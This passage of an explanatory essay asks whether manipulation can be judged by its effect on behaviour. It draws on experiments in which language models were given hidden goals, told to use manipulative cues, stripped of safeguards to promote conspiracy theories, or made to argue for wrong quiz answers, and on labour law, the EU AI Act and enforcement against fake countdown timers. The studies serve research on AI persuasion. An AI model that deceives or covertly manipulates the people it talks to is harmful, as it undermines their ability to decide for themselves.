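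Counting cues is also difficult. The language model that did the counting was right on about 95 percent of clear examples, but its labels matched human labels on only 57 percent of a set of difficult ones.

Akbulut and colleagues call their measure of outcomes "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because it records whether people changed their minds, not whether manipulative cues, ordinary arguments or both caused the change. They treat manipulation as a harm in itself, since it undermines a person's ability to reason, and assess harmful outcomes separately. They conclude that the frequency of manipulative cues doesn't reliably predict how much people change, so an evaluation has to measure both.

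*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes kinds of influence between AI agents by their process, then scores every kind by the change in outcome.

Neither model gave honest help, so the policy result doesn't show that honest and manipulative advice work equally well. The second model also had a hidden goal and argued for one side regardless of what the participant needed. Participants didn't seem to notice. In the policy task, they rated it an average of 3.6 out of 5 on whether its main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves.

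The study did include a model that was told simply to help people decide, but only in conversations with simulated users. It used manipulative cues in 1.9 percent of its responses, compared with 22.3 percent for the model with only a hidden goal and 64.5 percent for the one told to use them. Because no real person talked to it, we can't compare its effect on people with the other two models' effects.

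The cards were also meant to persuade, so they are not a baseline in the sense used here either. The study therefore measures the difference between the models' influence and the cards' influence, not the models' total influence.

A smaller trial, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025), did include a helpful model. In it, 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with one of three AI agents. The first tried to benefit the user, the second had a hidden manipulative aim, and the third had such an aim plus a set of established psychological tactics. People were susceptible to manipulation, but the manipulative agent with the tactics was no more effective than the one without them. However, the groups averaged fewer than 80 people, so the trial could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points between the two manipulative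 agents.

### Why a non-significant difference doesn't show equality

A significance test shows whether the results would be surprising if there were no real difference. If they wouldn't be surprising, the real difference may be zero or too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

In the policy task, 371 of 660 participants strengthened their view after talking to the model instructed to use cues, and 377 of 684 did so after talking to the model with only a hidden goal. The difference is 1.1 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.2 to 6.4. The model with only a hidden goal had an 8.3-point advantage over the cards, which the instructions might have increased by three quarters, cut in half or left unchanged. If the real difference were 5 points, an experiment of this size would miss it slightly more than half the time.

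The direction of the results is also a reason to doubt that the two models were exactly equal. The study compares them on 12 outcomes, covering participants' beliefs and actions, and the model instructed to use cues did better on all of them, sometimes by as little as 0.1 points. The results are not independent, because the same people contributed to several of them, but two equally effective models would usually produce a more mixed pattern.

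To show that two effects are nearly equal, researchers need an equivalence test, which takes three steps:

1. Before collecting data, they choose a margin, which is the largest difference they would consider too small to matter.
2. They estimate the difference and its 90 percent confidence interval.
3. They conclude that the effects are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This procedure wrongly declares equivalence at most about 5 percent of the time.

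For the share of participants who strengthened their view on a policy, the 90 percent interval for the difference between the two models runs from −3.4 to 5.6 percentage points. The models would therefore fail an equivalence test with a 5-point margin. They would pass with a 6-point margin, but choosing that margin after seeing the data would defeat the purpose of the test. If the models were equally effective, an experiment would need about 1,700 people per condition to have an 80 percent chance of passing with a 5-point margin, and about 10,600 with a 2-point margin.

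Statistics can't determine the right margin. Five points may not matter much for a petition, but they can easily decide an election.

Passing the test would show only that the effects are close, not identical, and only for the outcome the researchers tested. For example, two models could strengthen the same number of views while one led to many more donations.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

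Persuasion toward true and false beliefs is easier to compare if the same model argues for both sides. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each person then chatted with a language model that argued for or against the theory. A fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false and 2 percent true.

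The table shows the average change in belief, in points:

| Model | Rise after arguments for the theory | Fall after arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

In the first two rows, the two effects are not significantly different. Costello and colleagues explain that the equivalence bound is set by the end of the 95 percent interval farther from zero. For GPT-4o without safeguards, the difference between the two effects is 1.5 points, with an interval from −0.95 to 4.01. The study therefore supports equivalence only for a margin of at least 4.01 points, about a third of either effect. For the standard model, the bound is 3.59 points.

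These results are stronger evidence of near equality than the DeepMind policy results, where the uncertainty is larger relative to the effects. But groups with equal averages can have different distributions. After talking to GPT-4o without safeguards, 16 percent of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent of people who heard arguments for it. False persuasion more often produced small changes. A measure that included more than the average could therefore partly separate the two kinds of persuasion.

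The two sides also pushed people in opposite directions, but an auditor couldn't tell which direction was misleading without knowing whether a theory was true.

The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate honest from dishonest methods, because the models were allowed to lie for either side except when told to be accurate. When GPT-4o without safeguards argued against the theories, about 12 percent of its factual claims were false, compared with 27 percent when it argued for them.

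Telling standard GPT-4o to use only accurate claims gave the true side a clear advantage, partly because the model often didn't argue for a theory when told to. This happened in about 15 percent of the conversations with that instruction, and in those, belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.4 points. Among conversations where the model would have argued for whichever side it was given, the true side's advantage was only about 3 points, with an interval from almost zero to 6. Some false theories still gained support from accurate but misleading statements, like the innkeeper's sign about the loose plank.

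GPT-5.2 is missing from the table because it mostly refused to promote the theories. When told to argue for them, it usually argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. The other three newer models differed in whether they changed belief more when arguing for the theories or against them. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief more than it lowered it, while Gemini 3 Pro did the opposite, so an auditor couldn't identify the misleading side just by looking for the larger effect.

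Arguments for and against the theories differed more in their effect on what people were willing to post than on what they believed. Before and after the conversation, the people who talked to the four newer models wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theories reduced the share of people willing to post in support of them by 23.9 percentage points, while arguments for the theories increased it by at most 8.8 points, depending on the model. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. Measuring only beliefs would have missed this difference. But the posts were never published, so we don't know how many people would have shared them.

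The effects also differed in how well they survived a correction. In the first experiment, people who had heard arguments for a theory learned that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the experiment with the newer models, the effect of arguments against a theory persisted after a second conversation. The correction in the first experiment resembles the disclosure test, but it also included new arguments, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from learning about the deception.

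### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

Quiz questions are useful because researchers can score people's choices as right or wrong. In the main experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some answered alone, while others chatted with a persuader, who was either a person paid for success or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. A second experiment used DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions.

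| Persuader | Correct answers without persuasion | With truthful persuasion | With deceptive persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% |

Compared with the baseline, Claude's truthful persuasion raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points and its deception lowered it by 15.1. Because most people would have answered correctly anyway, the final answers alone would make truthful persuasion seem far more effective than deception. When Claude argued for the right answer, 82.4 percent of people chose it, and when it argued for the wrong one, only 44.9 percent did.

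The human persuaders changed accuracy by an average of 7.8 points in each direction, but these averages are uncertain. A rough calculation from the published standard deviations suggests that the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two effects extends at least 5 points on either side of zero.

Whether two effects are equal can also depend on the scale. Claude's deception had the larger effect in percentage points, lowering accuracy by 15.1 points while its truthful persuasion raised it by 12.2. The two effects were about equal in odds, because truthful persuasion roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer and deception roughly halved them. Truthful persuasion had the larger effect as a share of the largest possible change. Without persuasion, 29.8 percent of answers were wrong, so the gain was 41 percent of the largest possible gain, while the loss was 22 percent of the largest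 possible loss. DeepSeek's deception had the larger effect in both percentage points and odds.

With each further quiz question, people became about 1.6 percentage points less likely to follow Claude when it argued for the wrong answer. When it argued for the right one, the decline was about 0.5 points, which could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues think participants learned to discount the model after catching it arguing for wrong answers. There was no comparable decline for human persuaders. A long record of the quiz might therefore help an auditor recognize Claude's deception, but would be less useful for recognizing a human's.

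By contrast, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive explanations were more convincing than honest ones. People in its experiment judged whether news headlines were true, and deceptive explanations made them 14 percentage points less accurate than they were with no explanation.

### Vaccine reminders and betting offers

No trial has tested a pair exactly like the two game players, but researchers have randomly assigned people to receive health reminders or to stop receiving betting offers.

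*Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) tested eight kinds of text message about a COVID-19 booster on 3.66 million customers of an American pharmacy chain, some of whom received no message. The reminders increased the share who got the booster within 30 days by 1.05 percentage points, or 21 percent, which implies a baseline of about 5 percent. In another trial, *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, 12.39 percent of patients who received no reminder got a booster, and 13 of 14 messages raised this share significantly, by 0.73 to 1.93 percentage points.

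Reminders can have much larger effects. *The effect of mHealth application on improving childhood immunization coverage and timeliness* describes a trial with 400 infants in Ethiopia. In the group with text reminders, 79.5 percent of infants received the third dose of a combined vaccine on time, compared with 61.5 percent in the group without reminders.

*Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (Rockloff, Browne and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 regular bettors in Australia. One group opted out of all emails, texts and other direct marketing from their betting companies, while the other kept receiving them. Over two weeks, the group that opted out placed an average of 9.6 bets, and the other group placed 12.5.

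To put these trials on one scale, we can divide the amount of the behavior with the messages by the amount without them:

| Messages | Without | With | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster reminders from the pharmacy chain | 5.0% | 6.1% | 1.21 |
| Booster reminders in the second trial (13 of 14 messages) | 12.4% | 13.1% to 14.3% | 1.06 to 1.16 |
| Infant vaccine reminders in Ethiopia | 61.5% | 79.5% | 1.29 |
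| Betting marketing in Australia | 9.6 bets | 12.5 bets | 1.30 |

The Ethiopian reminders and the Australian marketing have almost the same ratio, but they aren't a matched pair, because one trial counts infants vaccinated on time and the other counts bets. An average of 2.9 extra bets could mean that most people bet a little more or that a few people bet a lot more, which would be different distributions of behavior. Vaccine trials with similar ratios can also have different effects in percentage points, since a ratio of 1.21 means only about one extra person in a hundred if the baseline is 5 percent.

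The betting result is also much less certain than the pharmacy result. The analysis excluded about 150 people who were assigned to opt out but never proved that they had. The 96 who remained may have been especially determined to bet less. Participants reported their own bets, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

The pharmacy trial was large enough to detect tiny differences between messages that were all meant to help. The most effective reminder, which suggested a time and place for the appointment, raised vaccination by 1.20 points, compared with 1.01 for the plain one. This difference is statistically much clearer than the one between the two models in DeepMind's policy task, but it is no reason to think either reminder was manipulative.

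Rockloff and colleagues found a more relevant difference in the betting trial when they measured harm rather than the number of bets. In each two-day survey, they asked about ten kinds of harm, such as distress about betting. People who still received the marketing reported an average of 0.77 harms per survey, compared with 0.25 for those who had opted out. But some bettors may have welcomed the offers and used them carefully. To distinguish them from people the marketing exploited, the researchers would have had to ask what each person wanted, as with the two game players.

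## What do courts and regulators look at besides the change in behavior?

An employer's warning and an employer's threat can change the same number of votes in a union election, so a judge who has to decide which one the employer made needs evidence beyond the change in votes. Regulators of AI systems and online shops also need evidence beyond the change in behavior, and the law often specifies what kind.

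### Predicting a plant closure or threatening one

Suppose 60 percent of the workers at a factory want a union, but only 40 percent vote for one after the owner tells them in a speech that a union could cost them their jobs. Support falls by the same 20 percentage points whether he was warning them or threatening them. He may have been warning them if the factory's main customer really would leave once costs rose, but he was threatening them if he would close a profitable factory to punish them.

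US labor law lets employers argue against unions as long as they don't threaten reprisals or force, or promise benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court explained where a prediction becomes a threat in *NLRB v. Gissel Packing Co.* (1969). Wire weavers at Sinclair, one of the companies in the case, were organizing a union. According to the oral argument transcript, Sinclair's president told them that the shop had been on thin ice since its last strike, and that he didn't intend to close the plant but a strike could lead to a closure.

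Under the Court's test, an employer may predict how a union will affect his company if he bases the prediction on objective facts and it concerns probable consequences beyond his control. He may also announce that management has already decided to close. But he is making a threat if he implies that he might act on his own initiative, for reasons known only to him and unrelated to economic necessity.

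The National Labor Relations Board, the agency that oversees union elections, had found that Sinclair threatened its workers, and the Court agreed. The union hadn't made any demands yet, so Sinclair had no support for its assumption that the union would have to strike. The company also admitted it had no basis for blaming unions for other plant closures in the area. The Court also considered that people who depend on an employer for their income pick up hints that a more independent listener might ignore.

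Later that year, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1969) read the decision as describing two ways in which a prediction can be unlawful. The employer may imply that he would deliberately cause the harm himself, or he may call some outside harm likely when there is no objective evidence for it. The test therefore covers both the man with the club and the innkeeper who invents a danger. If the same rule applied on the path to the footbridge, it would give these results:

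| Message | Objective evidence of the danger | Danger beyond the speaker's control | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ranger's warning about loose rocks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The threat by the man with the club | Yes | No | No |
| A false warning about a sound bridge | No | Yes | No |
| A sincere warning based on a hunch | No | Yes | No |
| A lie that happens to be true | Yes, but the speaker doesn't know it | Yes | Unclear |

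The sincere warning fails because the Court held that an employer's honest belief isn't enough. This makes the test easier to apply, since the Board can examine the employer's evidence without proving what he believed. But it also prevents an employer from sharing a hunch that is correct.

The last case is unclear because the Supreme Court's wording and the First Circuit's wording support different answers. The Supreme Court required the prediction to convey the employer's own belief, but the lying innkeeper doesn't believe the prediction. The First Circuit asked whether there was objective evidence of the danger, and the rotten supports are objective evidence.

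The exception for decisions management has already made largely matches Nozick's distinction between warnings and threats, but it may also protect an employer whose decision to close was meant to deter a union.

The change in behavior still matters for the remedy. If threats have made a fair election unlikely, the Board can order the employer to bargain with a union that once had majority support. The Board can consider how much the employer's conduct affected the election, and minor violations with little effect don't justify such an order. The Court cited a study of elections from 1960 to 1962 that the Board reran because of unfair conduct. Unions won 29 percent of the reruns after threats to close or move a plant, and 75 percent after threats to cut benefits or refuse to deal with the union.

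### What the EU's ban on manipulative AI requires

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain uses of AI, including some kinds of manipulation. A company that violates it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, divide the main ban on manipulation into four conditions, all of which must hold:

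1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behavior. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

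The end of the third condition closely resembles Dahl's definition of power. But under the Act, a changed decision counts only if it results from an impaired ability to decide and the other conditions are also met.

Suppose an AI assistant on a walker's phone can give her any of three messages about the bridge, each of which changes the decisions of 70 out of 100 walkers. We also assume the false messages are deliberate, since the guidelines generally don't treat a chatbot's incidental errors as deceptive techniques.

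| Message | Prohibited technique | Changed decision | Impaired ability to decide | Significant harm likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True warning that the bridge is unsafe | No | Yes | No | No |
| False warning that a sound bridge is unsafe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| False assurance that an unsafe bridge is sound | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the last message clearly meets every condition. Most walkers would lose no more than an afternoon to the false warning, and the guidelines treat even minor injuries such as bruises as too slight to count. This part of the Act therefore prohibits much less than what philosophers call manipulation, although the false warning might still violate consumer law.

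A regulator doesn't have to wait for behavior to change if the system has the objective of distorting behavior or is likely to distort it. The guidelines take this idea from EU consumer law, where authorities consider how an average consumer would typically react and don't have to prove that a certain percentage of people acted differently.

The guidelines also describe lawful persuasion, in which an AI system is open about its aims and how it works, gives relevant and accurate information, and leaves people able to evaluate that information and choose freely. For example, a system can openly analyze customers' emotions to give them better support, but it is manipulating them if it secretly analyzes their emotions to offer higher prices when they are most likely to buy. A system that warns drowsy drivers to rest is also acceptable, no matter how many drivers it persuades to stop.

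Consent can matter even when the technique is the same. According to the guidelines, a language course may use subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely agree. By this reasoning, the game company's reminder to the woman who asked for it is acceptable. The man who wrote that he wanted to quit has a better complaint, but he would also have to show that significant harm was likely. Losing one afternoon probably isn't enough, but a design that made him addicted and depressed could be.

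The ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. The Commission's example is a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback. The ban can therefore also cover an algorithm that happens to select exploitative notifications. But if the manipulative behavior is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions, the system doesn't count as using such techniques. An investigator therefore also has to look at how the provider tested the system and what it did about foreseeable harm.

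The Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). New rules that took effect the same day require chatbots to identify themselves as AI, partly to reduce manipulation. In the experiments on disclosure, however, AI labels hardly changed how persuasive messages were. From 2 December 2026, amendments to the Act also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. These bans concern what a system produces, so regulators can apply them without measuring its influence.

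The AI Office's early work was about parts of the Act other than manipulation. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the office's first formal requests for information, sent on 29 August 2026, which concerned the safety and security of general-purpose models, their training data, and copyright. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on a test of the rules that also didn't arise from a manipulation case. It is therefore still uncertain how strictly regulators will interpret "significant harm" in a manipulation case.

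### Finding false countdown timers

Many online shops show a timer that counts down to the end of an offer. If the price goes up at zero, the timer gives shoppers useful information, though it may also rush them. If the offer continues after that, the timer is false. A shopper who visits once sees the same digits either way, so the two timers are a matched pair, much like the true and false signs at the bridge.

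*Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur et al., 2019) found false timers without studying any shoppers. The researchers' software visited about 53,000 product pages on some 11,000 English-language shopping sites, put products in the cart and went on toward the checkout. It saved the text on each page and grouped similar passages. The researchers then searched these groups for dark patterns, which are designs that steer users toward choices they might not otherwise make.

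To check the timers, the software returned to the sites every four hours for five days and took screenshots. The researchers called a timer deceptive if it restarted with the same offer, or if it ran out and the offer remained valid. Of 393 timers on 361 sites, 157 (40 percent) were deceptive. The true number may be higher, because a timer set for a week wouldn't have run out in five days.

The researchers found 29 deceptive messages about what other customers were doing, mostly by reading the web pages' code. Some sites used a random number generator to produce the number of people supposedly looking at a product. The researchers had to skip messages generated on a site's servers because they couldn't see how the site produced them.

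Regulators now use similar methods. Wong (2026) reports in *3 retailers caught using misleading website features such as fake visitor counts* that Singapore's consumer regulator found random visitor numbers in the source code of a travel shop's website. A mattress shop's checkout timers had no effect on whether customers could buy anything. A clothing shop labeled items "almost sold out" although it ordered its goods on demand and kept little or no stock.

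The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined the furniture retailer Wayfair £4.8 million in October 2026. Wayfair had advertised one-day deals with countdown timers, but many of the products stayed at the same price or became cheaper after the deadline. According to the CMA's *Wayfair* (2025) case page, the investigators had set out to establish whether the sales ended on time, which they could determine from the prices alone.

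Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CMA Uses New Consumer Powers To Fine Firms £6 Million* (2026) explains that UK law treats a false time limit as automatically unfair if its purpose is to rush customers into a decision. The CMA therefore doesn't have to show how many people bought a sofa because of the timer. The law firm adds that this was the regulator's first case under the new law in which it didn't order compensation, perhaps because customers' losses were hard to quantify. As with union elections, the effect on behavior matters more for deciding how to respond to a violation than for deciding whether one occurred.

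A claim can also be misleading when its numbers are accurate. The mattress company Emma Sleep advertised "High Demand!" for a mattress and said people had viewed it 6,458 times in 24 hours. According to Mondaq's *UK Consumer Law Revolution*, the company sold only seven that day and had normal stock. Even if the view count was correct, it didn't mean the mattress was about to sell out. Although sales figures record customers' behavior, here they served to check the claim, which didn't require knowing how many of the seven buyers had believed it.

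### Vague rules and slow investigations

Critics can object that these tests leave too much to officials' judgment. Sinclair argued that the line between a prediction and a threat was too vague for a rule that restricts speech. The Supreme Court replied that an employer knows his own workplace best and can at least avoid deliberate exaggerations that he has reason to think will mislead his workers. This answers an employer who exaggerates, but not one who sincerely fears a closure and can't prove it is likely.

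Officials and judges can also judge the same words differently. In a later case published by Justia, the Board found that a plant manager's letter illegally threatened closure and layoffs, but an appeals court overturned that finding. The AI Act doesn't define "manipulative techniques" or "significant harm", and the guidelines leave much to case-by-case assessment.

Rules can be more precise where the facts are simple. Emma Sleep agreed in a court order not to use a countdown timer on a promotion if the company runs the same or a substantially similar one within 28 days after the timer ends, or 21 days for Black Friday sales. A shop can check these dates on a calendar. But the order also has to cover "substantially similar" promotions because sellers can rename their offers. The mattress shop in Singapore kept a one-week "Flash Sale" going for nearly two years by repeatedly renaming it.

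Investigations can also take a long time. In early 1968, half of the contested cases before the National Labor Relations Board took more than 388 days from the complaint to a decision, and a union can lose its support in that time. The CMA began investigating Emma Sleep in 2022 and got its court order in May 2026. Its Wayfair case took only eleven months, partly because a new law lets it impose fines without going to court and partly because Wayfair admitted the violation.

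Even with these powers, the regulator can't investigate everyone. Gordons' *CMA reflects on its launch of direct consumer enforcement* (2026) reports that the CMA opened investigations into 14 businesses in the first year and sent 157 advisory and warning letters. The Gissel test didn't end threats either. Most employers threatened to close plants during union campaigns in 1998 and 1999, according to a survey of union organizers in 407 elections that Multinational Monitor describes. The organizers may have counted some lawful predictions as threats, but that would suggest the two are hard to tell apart.

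A test based only on the size of the effect would avoid some of these costs but make more errors. Suppose the 393 timers that Mathur and colleagues found all changed shoppers' behavior equally, and that the 236 they didn't classify as deceptive were honest. A regulator who knew only the effect would have to treat all the timers alike. Banning them all would be wrong for 236 (60 percent), and allowing them all would be wrong for 157 (40 percent). An inspector who looked at the sites and misjudged one timer in five would make about 79 errors, half as many as allowing them all.

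In the labor case, a limit on how much an employer's statements may change votes would be worst for workers when the danger is real. Honest news that a plant will close is likely to change many votes, so the limit would be more likely to prohibit that news than a mild threat that few workers believed. The Gissel test also prohibits some true warnings, but only those the employer can't support with evidence.

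Measuring the effect can also be difficult. A factory holds its union election once, and nobody can observe how the same workers would have voted without the owner's speech. The Supreme Court declined to make the National Labor Relations Board investigate why individual workers had signed cards supporting a union, calling such an inquiry "endless and unreliable". Other courts have avoided the problem by considering what a kind of conduct tends to do. In *Frito-Lay Inc v. National Labor Relations Board*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit asked whether an employer's questioning of workers tended to be coercive, and the Board didn't have to prove that it had actually coerced anyone.

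How hard it is to look beyond behavior depends largely on where the evidence is. Mathur and colleagues could go through the product pages in about 90 hours with two ordinary computers because shops show their timers to everyone. When an AI model words its arguments differently for each user, there is no public page to check. To judge the model's techniques, a regulator would need the company's records of the conversations and the instructions it gave the model. Someone would then have to decide which messages were manipulative. In the Google DeepMind study, human raters and the model that labeled the messages often disagreed about the difficult ones.
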